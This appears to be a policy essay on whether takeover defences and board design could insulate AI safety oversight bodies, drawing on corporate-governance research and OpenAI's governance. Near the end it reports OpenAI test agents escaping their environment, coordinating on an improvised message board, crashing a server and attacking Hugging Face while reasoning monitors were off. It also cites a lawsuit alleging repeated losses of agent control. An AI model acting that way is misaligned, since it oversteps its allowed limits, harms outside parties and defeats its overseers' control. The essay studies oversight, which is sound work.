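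In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, more than twice what Air Products had offered. Share prices in general had risen a lot by then, so the higher price doesn't prove that the directors were right about Airgas's value in 2011.

The delay also gave the new directors time to examine the company's evidence, and to change their minds, before anyone could overturn the board's decision. People who join a board as a minority may come round to the majority's view because of social pressure, but Chandler gave weight to these directors' change of mind partly because they had insisted on fresh advice. A new member of a safety body would need something similar, such as the right to commission an outside test of a model.

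### The dispute over company value

In 2005 Bebchuk and Cohen reported, using data from 1995 to 2002, that companies with staggered boards had meaningfully lower values, measured by Tobin's Q, than companies without them. They also found evidence that staggered boards established in a company's charter caused the lower value. In 2007 Olubunmi Faleye found a similar gap, even among complex companies, which might be expected to benefit most from experienced directors.

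As with pills, such comparisons can mislead because companies choose whether to adopt the defence. Suppose staggering has no effect on value, and that of 200 companies, 100 are weak, with a Tobin's Q of 1.0, and 100 are strong, with a Q of 1.6. Weak companies worry more about takeovers, so 70 of them have staggered boards, compared with 30 of the strong ones. The companies with staggered boards have an average Q of 1.18, and the others 1.42. A researcher who looked only at those averages would wrongly conclude that staggering lowers value.

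Controlling for size, industry and profits helps, but researchers can't control for everything directors knew when they made the choice. Later studies therefore looked for changes over time, or for changes companies had not chosen.

In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe compared companies before and after they adopted or dropped a staggered board, using data starting in 1978. Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of fixed differences between weak and strong companies. They also matched each company that changed its board in a given year with a similar one that had started with the same board structure and kept it. Value tended to rise at companies that adopted staggered boards and fall at companies that dropped them.

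In the more cautious version they published in 2017, they found no evidence that staggered boards lowered company value in general, and a positive link between staggering and value at companies that innovated or depended heavily on relationships with staff, customers and suppliers. But the companies they matched still chose when to change their board structure. A board that expected several good years might have adopted staggered terms just beforehand, and the comparison would then make staggering look like the cause of the improvement.

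The Airgas rulings offered a way around this problem because they also changed the rules for other companies. The October ruling weakened staggered boards by letting shareholders bring the second election forward, and the November ruling reversed this. If investors thought staggered boards were harmful, shares in companies that had them should have risen after the first ruling and fallen after the second, compared with other shares. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, found this pattern. Cohen and Wang published a version of the study in 2013.

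Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov challenged the result, reporting versions of the test in which it was no longer statistically significant. Cohen and Wang ran further checks in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017) and stood by their conclusion. Even if they are right, the original study measures what investors expected during a few weeks in 2010. Investors may have marked down staggered boards because they hoped for takeover premiums, rather than because they thought protected directors ran their companies badly.

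Amihud later wrote *Do Staggered Boards Matter for Firm Value?* (2018) with Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon. They found that staggered boards had no significant average effect on company value after controlling for characteristics that influence both value and the choice of board. Their explanation was that staggering helps some companies and hurts others, which would explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies.

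The cleanest test comes from Massachusetts, which imposed staggered boards on companies incorporated there in 1990, after a British company made a hostile bid for Norton, a local manufacturer. Most of the affected companies therefore had staggered boards because of the law, not because of their own prospects. In *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, Daines, Li and Wang compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere over the 14 years around the law. According to Cooley's *Staggered boards good for shareholders* (2022), the two groups had very similar trends in value for the seven years before the law.

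After 1990 the Massachusetts companies became more valuable than the comparison group. They also invested more in equipment and research, produced more and better patents, and became more profitable. The gains were concentrated in innovating companies, especially those that Wall Street watched closely. Cooley quotes one of the researchers, from Stanford, who called the evidence on value "so stable and so large".

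This design deals with selection better than the others, but it covers only one state and one law. Massachusetts had many technology companies, and some may have done well in the 1990s for reasons that the matching did not capture. Other research suggests that the benefits of takeover defences fade as a company ages.

Investors seem to lose money when a staggered board blocks a bid for their company. The evidence that staggered boards harm companies in general is much weaker, and the Massachusetts results suggest that innovative companies may gain from them. An AI company could probably adopt a staggered board without a large loss of value.

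### What a safety body would gain

Staggered terms would protect a safety body from removal by vote for one to two years, provided that shareholders had no quicker way to change the majority. That is long compared with most release decisions; Anthropic's delay of November 2026, for instance, was for at least six weeks. By the time a challenger won a second election, the company would probably have released, changed or replaced the model in dispute.

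However, a challenger may need only one election if the sitting directors are divided. The protection is weakest when the vote is close, which is also when outside pressure is likely to matter most. Suppose a board of nine halts a release by five votes to four. A challenger then has to replace only one of the five, and can do so at the first election if one of their seats is up. After a vote of eight to one, the challenger would have to replace four of the eight and would need two elections.

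Staggered terms protect whoever holds the seats, including allies of management. If executives have filled five of nine seats with people who approve every release, shareholders who want more caution may also need two elections to vote out that majority. The sitting majority can use its other powers in the meantime, as Airgas's directors did when they put the chief executive back on the board.

The rules on vacancies and board size therefore matter as much as the length of terms. A charter could fix the number of seats and let whoever elected a departing director choose the replacement. For example, if a safety-minded director elected by an outside trust resigned, the trust, rather than the remaining directors, would fill the seat.

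Bebchuk and colleagues point out that a company could also protect directors from executives, but not from shareholders, by creating a staggered board through a bylaw. Executives can't change the bylaw without a majority of the board, so an independent majority can keep the staggered terms, but shareholders can repeal the bylaw. This would suit a company worried mainly about its own managers, though it would do little against investors who wanted a faster release.

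Companies can adopt staggered terms much more easily before their shares are listed. After about 1990, shareholders of listed companies largely stopped approving new staggered boards, and managers' proposals for them fell from 88 in 1986 to ten in 2000. Yet the proportion of newly listed companies with staggered boards rose from 34% in 1991–92 to 82% in 1999. Large American companies now mostly elect all directors every year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but Anthropic's listing documents provide for a staggered board with three classes of directors once its founders' special voting stock is gone.

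## What companies do once protected from takeover

With a staggered board and a poison pill in place, directors and the managers they supervise can worry much less about losing their jobs in a takeover. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how they use that freedom. The answer matters for an AI oversight body, because the rules that let directors hold back a model would also let them neglect their work.

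### Slack or patience

Henry Manne argued in 1965 that the threat of takeover disciplines managers. If they run a company badly, its share price falls, and someone can buy the company cheaply and replace them. Managers who don't fear this may work less hard, overpay themselves or buy other companies just to run a bigger one. *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2023), a survey of the field, contrasts this view with a rival one, that protection mostly benefits shareholders.

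The rival view rests partly on investors' impatience. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each, and it spends $1 a share on research that will eventually bring in $3 a share. The shares are now worth $12, but investors can see the spending and can't judge the research, so the price drops to $9. A bidder who understands the research offers $10.50, and shareholders accept, giving up $1.50 a share without knowing it. Managers who expect this won't start the research unless something protects them from such a bid.

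This theory only partly applies to safety delays. The research in the example eventually earns shareholders a return, so protected managers who care about the company's value will choose it. When a delay benefits outsiders instead, protection removes a penalty for choosing it but gives managers no new reason to do so.

Protection can also make a company's promises more believable. A customer or partner who invests in working with a company risks having a new owner change the terms, and a takeover defence reduces that risk. A promise to test models thoroughly might be more believable for the same reason, although the existing managers could still break it.

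Takeover defences may mainly encourage patience in young companies and slack in older ones. Karpoff, Johnson and Yi followed companies for 15 years after their shares were first listed. Defences added value at first, then began to reduce it four or five years after listing. Young companies depend more on a few big customers and partners, and their managers tend to own more of the stock. Yet companies rarely drop their defences as they age, removing one in only 1.3% of the company-years in the sample. If Anthropic followed the average pattern, its defences would start to reduce shareholder value around 2030 or 2031.

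### Counting entrenchment

To test these theories on many companies, economists needed a measure of protection. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built one in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003) from a list of 24 provisions at about 1,500 large American companies. A company scored one point for each provision that weakened its shareholders, such as a staggered board, a poison pill or a ban on shareholders calling special meetings. Two provisions, secret ballots and a voting system that helps large minorities win a board seat, strengthen shareholders, so a company scored a point for each one it lacked.

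The average score was about 9. Gompers and his colleagues called companies with 5 points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships". In 1990 IBM and Wal-Mart were among the democracies, while Time Warner and K Mart were among the dictatorships.

A dollar invested in September 1990 in the "democracies", the companies with the strongest shareholder rights, would have grown to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the "dictatorships", those with the weakest. After adjusting for company size and other known influences on share prices, the gap was 8.5% a year. By 1999, each extra point on the index of restrictions on shareholder rights was associated with a Tobin's Q about 0.11 lower. Companies with weak shareholder rights were less profitable, grew more slowly, spent more on equipment and buildings, and bought more companies, a pattern that looks a lot like lax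 management.

The gap in returns narrowed to 5% to 6% a year when each company counted equally, or when the comparison adjusted for industry differences. Gompers and colleagues made no strong claim about cause, since companies had chosen their own provisions. They noted that managers who foresaw bad years might have protected themselves beforehand, but found no evidence of this.

The index is crude, too. It gives a staggered board the same weight as a pension payout triggered by a takeover, and it treats a 51% voting requirement like one of 100%. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, cut the list to six provisions:

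- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws
- supermajority votes for mergers
- supermajority votes for charter changes
- poison pills
- golden parachutes, which are payouts to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

They picked the six provisions that large investors had most consistently voted against, and checked their choice by interviewing six takeover practitioners. Companies with more of these provisions tended to have lower value, while the other 18 provisions showed no such link. Between 1990 and 2003, buying shares in companies with none of the six and betting against those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year more than expected.

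Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell also checked whether the correlation arose because weak companies adopted more defences. Companies with high scores in 1990 were worth less at the end of the period even after controlling for their value in 1990, and companies that added provisions during the period tended to lose value. Neither check is conclusive. Catan's study of pills found the same kind of correlation, but the loss in value came before companies adopted the pill. Protection could still do harm in such cases by preventing a buyer from taking over a weak company and fixing it.

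It is unclear whether a higher score on the 24-point index means more protection. Early studies found no link between the score and a company's chance of being bought, perhaps because likely targets adopt more defences. After correcting for this, Karpoff and two other colleagues found that higher scores reduced the chance of a takeover. Most evidence suggests that golden parachutes make takeovers easier rather than harder.

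Karpoff and Wittry also report a proposal by Cremers, Masconale and Sepe that a takeover defence's effect on a company's value depends on how the company adopts it. Defences that need shareholders' approval, such as staggered boards, tend to raise value, while those that directors can adopt alone, such as poison pills, tend to lower it. If that is right, an oversight body that shareholders accepted in the charter should lower a company's value less than one that directors created to protect themselves.

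### Why the link with share returns disappeared

The extra returns did not last. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, repeated the calculations for 2000 to 2008 and found no abnormal returns from either index. The indices' links with Tobin's Q and operating performance remained.

These results are consistent with each other if investors had learned to tell the companies apart. Suppose a well-run company earns $1.20 a share each year and an entrenched one earns $1. Investors who know this might pay $12 for the first and $10 for the second, and earn 10% on either. Buying the well-run company brings an extra return only if its price hasn't adjusted yet. If both shares cost $11 in 1990, shareholders in the well-run company would make a one-time gain of $1 a share as investors learned the difference, and shareholders in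 the entrenched company would take a one-time loss of the same size.

Earnings announcements support this explanation. Until the end of 2001, well-governed companies tended to surprise investors and analysts more favourably than badly governed ones, but not after that. At about the same time, press coverage of corporate governance jumped, as did the number of shareholder resolutions about it.

So the disappearance of the returns doesn't show that entrenchment is harmless. Entrenchment is still linked with lower company value, although it may not be the cause, because companies choose their defences. For the same reason that the returns disappeared, the return on an AI company's shares after listing will be a poor measure of the cost of its oversight body. Anthropic had described its trust before investors bought shares in November 2026, so any discount they wanted should already have been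 in the price.

### The quiet life

Companies choose their charters but mostly can't control when a state legislature changes the law. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025) counts at least 157 laws against hostile takeovers that 43 states have passed since 1982. Economists have studied business combination laws most. Under these laws, a buyer whose stake passes a set size without the board's prior approval must wait, typically three to five years, before merging with the company or selling off much of it.

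Researchers usually estimate the effect of a new takeover law by comparing changes at companies it covers with changes at similar companies it doesn't. If profit margins fall by two percentage points at the covered companies and rise by one point at the others, the estimated effect is a fall of three points. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. Researchers can therefore compare plants in the same place whose owners fall under different laws, which removes the effect of local booms and slumps.

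Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used data on individual plants to study laws that protected managers from takeover. When a law protected managers, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants but opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, their earlier study of whole companies, put the rise in pay at 1% to 2%, or about $500 a year.

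The paper suggests that these managers preferred a quiet life, because they seem to have avoided unpleasant decisions and did not expand their companies for the sake of size. At an AI company, that preference could help or harm safety. Managers who dislike conflict may put off a risky launch, but they may also put off telling a team that its model isn't safe enough. If nobody can remove the members of an oversight body, they might find it easiest to approve whatever managers send them.

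Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that the harm from takeover defences depends on competition. According to Karpoff and Wittry's survey, they linked the defences to worse operating performance and lower share returns, at least in industries with little competition. A likely reason is that a lax company soon loses customers to strong rivals, which disciplines its managers even when the company is protected from takeover. Frontier AI developers compete hard, so protection might make them only slightly more lax. But competition is also one of the main pressures an oversight body has to resist.

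### Do protected companies invent more?

Julian Atanassov found in 2013 that companies innovated less after anti-takeover laws covered them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if protection freed managers to think long term and invest in new technology. Karpoff and Wittry reached a similar result in 2018, but disagreed with him about which laws mattered. Daniel Keum later showed that some of these findings changed with the statistical set-up, and concluded that protection is associated with more innovation.

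Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian (2018) compared companies where shareholder votes on takeover defences had narrowly passed or failed, and found that defences increased innovation. However, Karpoff and Wittry's survey lists this study among those that found less innovation. Two other studies in the survey found a positive link between defences and innovation, and one found no significant link.

Patents rose at companies covered by the Massachusetts law on staggered boards after it was passed, which is some evidence that protection from takeover has benefits. But patents are an awkward measure for judging a safety body. A protected AI company might patent more because it was building more capable systems, without spending any more on testing them.

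### Doubts about the anti-takeover laws

*Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) showed that the results of studies of state takeover laws depend heavily on the laws' setting. How much protection a new law adds depends on the state's other laws, the company's existing defences and the court decisions in force at the time. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws that protected them, so for those companies the law was hardly an outside event. Accounting for these factors substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies.

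Baker repeated their main test on data from 1976 to 1995. In a simple version, business combination laws seemed to affect all seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt. With controls for the legal setting, only the effects on debt, overheads and growth in assets remained statistically significant. The estimates changed less than this suggests, because several lost significance after only a small change.

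Baker then addressed a problem with the standard calculation. Because states passed their laws in different years, it ends up comparing companies that get a law with companies that already have one. If profits decline slowly for a decade after one state passes a law in 1986, companies in a state that passes the same law in 1990 may look fine by comparison, even if the law is hurting both groups. Using newer methods that avoid such comparisons, Baker found little evidence that the laws had any reliable effect.

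Another concern is that many studies rely on the same laws. By 2018, 81 papers had used them to study outcomes ranging from wages to debt. If the laws had no effect and each paper ran one test at the usual 5% level, about four would still report an effect by chance. Most papers run many tests, which raises the expected number of false findings.

The most basic objection is legal. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that the laws added nothing to the protection boards already had from the shadow pill. If they are right, the quiet-life hypothesis and the innovation results that rely on the same laws lose much of their support. But a law that adds no protection can't show what protection does, so Baker's finding is weak evidence that protection is harmless.

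Close shareholder votes avoid some of these problems. A company where 50.5% of votes favour dropping a defence is probably much like one where 49.5% do, so a difference that appears just after the vote is more likely to come from the result. Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe found that share prices rose when proposals to drop a defence narrowly passed. They later found that these votes also led to more takeovers and higher premiums. This is some of the better evidence that defences cost shareholders money. But it covers only companies where shareholders were already unhappy enough to propose a change, and some of those companies dropped one defence and then added another.

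### Injuries, pollution and other harm

Share prices and patents are poor measures of harm to other people, which is what an AI oversight body is supposed to affect. Few studies link takeover protection directly to injuries or pollution, and there is even less evidence on product recalls.

Delaware's courts made hostile takeovers harder in the mid-1990s. In *With Greater Power Comes Greater Responsibility?*, Kacperczyk (2009) used this change to study how protection from takeover affected 878 American companies between 1991 and 2002. Greater protection led companies to pay more attention to local communities and the natural environment, but not to employees, minorities or customers. Companies that paid more attention also gained value over the long term. But she measured attention rather than harm, and a company can fund an environmental programme without polluting any less.

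The evidence looks a little worse for employees. Rayfield and Unsal found that companies with more takeover protection faced more lawsuits from their employees. Research using the state takeover laws has also linked protection to more breaches of workplace safety rules and larger fines, although accidents, if anything, fell. That combination is hard to interpret, and this research relies on laws that may not have protected companies from takeover.

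More is known about how financial pressure affects safety. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to a target seem to work staff harder and cut spending to reach it. Managers at an AI company about to report quarterly results could be similarly tempted to bring a launch forward.

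Lenders can have a similar effect. Loans often come with conditions, such as a minimum level of profit, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more control. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) compares companies that broke a condition with companies that did not, and reports a 22% rise in accidents after a breach. Takeover defences would not prevent this, because lenders don't need shareholder votes to use that control.

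Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed companies. Relief from quarterly reporting could explain this, which would support the case for insulation. Closer supervision could explain it equally well, because managers after a buyout answer to one powerful owner who can dismiss them at any time.

Shareholders sometimes push companies to do less harm. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) uses data from individual plants to study companies targeted by environmental activist investors. These companies cut toxic releases, greenhouse gases and cancer-causing pollution, mainly by spending more on equipment to reduce emissions rather than simply by producing less. Air quality improved within a mile of the plants. Strong takeover defences might have let these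 companies' boards ignore the activists, and could likewise let an AI company's board ignore investors who want more safety testing.

The most useful workplace study for an oversight body is about directors' independence from managers. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began to require that most directors of a listed company be independent. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared companies that had to change their boards with those that already met the rule, and they describe the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). At companies that had to change, injury and illness rates fell by 9% of the average relative to the others, and the chance of a safety violation fell by 17%. Switching to a fully independent audit committee also made workplaces safer.

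The new boards seem to have achieved this with ordinary tools. Their companies spent more on safety relative to sales and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets. An AI oversight body could ask for both, although a pay target would need a measure of model safety that managers couldn't easily manipulate.

Guo and Wang argue that independent directors did better because their careers depended more on shareholders' approval. This explanation counts against insulating a safety body from shareholders. The gains came mainly at companies where long-term investors who favoured good treatment of employees held a lot of the stock. They were also larger where lawsuits and press coverage threatened directors' reputations, and smaller where competition was strong. An AI company whose investors want a fast release might see much less benefit.

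### Can these findings guide AI oversight?

Most of the takeover studies measure value to shareholders, so a cautious company can look the same as a lazy one in their results. Suppose two companies each lose 5% of their value after adopting a staggered board. The first company's directors waste the money on perks, while the second's delay a product and spare outsiders harm worth four times the cost of the delay. Tobin's Q falls equally at both, so a researcher would count both as evidence of entrenchment. Even the higher wages in the quiet-life studies were a loss only to shareholders.

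The opposite error is also possible. An AI company that used its takeover protection to release models faster than outsiders would want, and profited from doing so, would look like a success for long-term investment.

The studies also rarely separate directors from managers. Gompers and colleagues use "management" to mean both, and their index includes severance pay and lawsuit protection for executives. The evidence of slack therefore comes largely from companies where the defences protected both groups. An AI company could insulate its safety body and still leave the chief executive easy to dismiss. That arrangement might produce less slack, but hardly any of the takeover research tests it. A separate problem is how far chief executives control the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

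Closed-end funds, which are listed investment funds with a fixed number of shares, may be a closer match because their directors mainly supervise the firm that manages the money. Matthew Souther found in 2016 that funds with more takeover defences were worth less, charged higher expenses and paid their directors more. So a protected overseer can become expensive and lenient even when its main job is to supervise someone else. An AI company could guard against part of this by having someone outside the oversight board set its members' pay.

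Rare disasters are the hardest outcome to study. Suppose that protecting an oversight body halves a company's yearly chance of a disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. In a study of 1,500 companies over ten years, half of them protected, the expected number of disasters would be seven or eight in the unprotected group and about four in the protected one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four, so researchers could easily miss a real and important benefit. With only five frontier AI developers, collecting the same amount of data would take 3,000 years.

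Standard statistical practice can hide a disaster. In the data behind Baker's main comparison, the most extreme half a percent of values at each end were replaced with milder ones. Economists do this routinely so that errors and other odd figures don't distort the average, but it would also shrink the worst loss in the sample. A company's share price also can't fall below zero, however much damage the company does to others.

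Workplace injuries are common enough to study, but they may be a poor guide to catastrophes, since a factory with few falls and cuts can still explode. Takeover research is more useful for estimating how much it costs to insulate a board in ordinary years. If insulation cost a $500 billion company 2% of its value, or $10 billion, it would have to remove a one-in-100 chance of a $1 trillion disaster to break even. Whether a protected board would remove that chance depends largely on what its members know about the AI model and who informs them.

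## How management can capture its overseers

Capture happens when an oversight body comes to serve the people it should be checking. Takeover defences don't prevent this, because managers can influence a board without buying a share or winning a vote. They can help choose its members, affect their pay, control what information they get, narrow what they may decide, or get them dismissed.

### Who picks the members

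In the 1990s many American chief executives sat on the committee that nominated new directors, and some companies had no such committee. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Shivdasani and Yermack compared both groups with companies that kept the chief executive out of the process. Where the chief executive was involved, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with a conflict of interest, such as lawyers or consultants who did business with the company. Their share prices also reacted less favourably when they appointed an independent director. Investors seem to have doubted the independence of directors whom the chief executive had helped to choose.

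Stock exchange rules now leave nominations to independent directors at most listed companies, but a chief executive can still suggest names. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, counts directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, which avoids having to find out who suggested them. The more co-opted directors a board had, the less likely it was to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay did not depend more on performance. The share of directors who were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office predicted close supervision better than the usual measure, the share of directors who were independent.

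Boards have less reason to dismiss successful chief executives, and because these executives stay longer, they accumulate more co-opted directors. The study controls for time in office, but that may not remove the whole effect of success.

*It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined friendships between directors and chief executives. The usual test of independence covers money and family, and 87% of the boards in the paper's sample of large American companies passed it. Only 62% still passed when the test also covered social ties, such as a shared university or home region. Boards that passed both tests paid the chief executive less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to results.

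Directors who are reluctant to cut a chief executive's pay seem unlikely to be much more willing to block a launch, though none of this research shows that a co-opted board would approve a dangerous product.

OpenAI has protected its board well against investors. Since October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the commercial company through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Investors who want faster releases therefore can't vote in a new board. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its right to appoint directors.

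The weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Altman is one of the nine, so he can vote on who supervises him. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

By the measure in *Co-opted Boards*, this board is about 82% co-opted, because nine of its eleven directors joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. The exceptions are Altman and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The measure is crude because it counts Bret Taylor, the board's chair, who joined as part of the settlement that ended the 2023 crisis, and Paul Christiano, who fills a seat that state officials insisted on.

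Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for filling the seat. He founded a nonprofit that researches AI alignment and has evaluated AI models for the US government. The Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the only other director who sits solely on the Foundation's board.

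Christiano is not an obvious ally of management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he knows how the company works but may have old loyalties there.

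### Who pays

An overseer can depend on a company's success without drawing a salary from its managers. The Foundation owns about 26% of the commercial company, according to Stokel-Walker. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, values the stake at close to $200 billion. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could have given to charity.

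OpenAI's charter tries to deal with this conflict. On safety and security, directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires. But a director could still argue in good faith that the mission depends on a rich Foundation, or on OpenAI staying ahead of a less careful rival.

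Some directors have outside business interests tied to OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, reports that Altman and D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's four members when it became independent of management in 2024. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Most of the commercial company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which outside interests disqualify someone from counting as independent.

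Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to add more, so the board has more reason to please the company as the fund runs down. A safety body that cost $30 million a year could run for five years on $150 million, and would probably feel this pressure least in the first year.

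OpenAI's safety committee relies on a strong formal right to resources rather than a fund. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. However, in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its charitable work. The committee's members are part-time directors.

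### Why a stricter board may learn less

Choosing tougher overseers can backfire if they depend on managers for information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and supervises the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The stricter the board, the more the chief executive has to lose by being candid. Shareholders may therefore be better off with a friendlier board, because the chief executive will tell it more.

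A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could affect a safety committee. Suppose a manager is planning several doubtful releases. If the manager tells the committee about a release, the committee gives advice worth $4 million to the manager, but a blocked release costs the manager $10 million. If the manager stays silent, the committee discovers one doubtful release in five.

| Committee | Manager's average result from telling | Manager's average result from silence | Doubtful releases blocked |
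|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: blocks 30% of those it knows about | Gain of $1 million | Loss of $0.6 million | 30% |
| Strict: blocks 80% of those it knows about | Loss of $4 million | Loss of $1.6 million | 16% |

The manager tells the lenient committee everything and the strict one nothing. The strict committee ends up blocking about half as many doubtful releases.

But appointing a lenient committee may not solve the problem. An AI company employs its own experts, so a few part-time directors may have little technical advice to offer. If their advice were worth only $1 million, the manager would do better to stay silent with either committee.

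Independent information helps more. If outside testers or the committee's own staff could discover four in five doubtful releases, hiding one from the strict committee would cost the manager $6.4 million on average, compared with $4 million for reporting it. The manager would then report every case, including those the testers would have missed. A rule requiring disclosure could have the same effect, but only if someone can detect a breach and the penalty is large enough.

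Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting advising and monitoring between separate boards, as some European companies do. Managers might tell more to an advisory board that couldn't block anything. At an AI company, this would stop working once managers realised that the advisers were passing everything on to the safety committee.

The model represents management as one person with one set of interests. In a real AI company, hundreds of people know something about an AI system's safety, and some of them would want to tell the committee. How freely they can speak may therefore matter as much as how strict the committee is.

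### What OpenAI's committee hears

When the Safety and Security Committee became independent in September 2024, OpenAI said that the company's leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the board needed reports from the Safety Advisory Group, a lower-level body, to check the chief executive, yet the chief executive appointed that group.

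California's agreement added another source of information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive any information about AI safety and security that managers share with that board. Managers therefore can't brief the board on these subjects without also informing Kolter, but they can still withhold information from both.

In the summer of 2026, managers apparently didn't know what was happening either. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, groups of AI agents escaped their test environment and, in July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from OpenAI's disclosures. The agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was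 not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running during these tests, and the company realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. As of September, the company had not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warning signs. Briefings before a release would have come too late, because the models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee would have needed reports of near misses as they happened.

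Rules that OpenAI announced in August could supply such reports. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that automated monitors must alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or test. Sending the same alerts to the committee would take little extra work, provided it had staff to read them.

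The committee gained a member in 2026, but the bigger change may have been among the staff who assess risks. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI denied this in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), saying that the team still existed and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, responsibility is split by subject. Specialists may do better work this way, but the committee then depends more on the head of safety to combine their findings.

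In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed company rules when working with outside safety groups. This is only their side of the dispute, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who works on safety. But staff who aren't sure why the three were fired may become more cautious about what they tell anyone, including the committee.

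Even the state has struggled to get information. In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If they are true, a part-time committee without subpoena powers can hardly expect to be told everything.

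Meta's Oversight Board had a similar problem despite its secure funding. In 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the board asked about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts. Facebook answered that the system affected only a small number of decisions. Leaked documents, rather than any rule in the board's charter, later revealed that it covered millions of users, and the board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

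### What the overseers may decide

OpenAI's safety committee began with little independence or power. In May 2024 it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it, according to OpenAI (2024). By September Altman had left the committee, and it could delay a release. California's 2025 agreement kept it as a committee of the nonprofit's board and required the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security.

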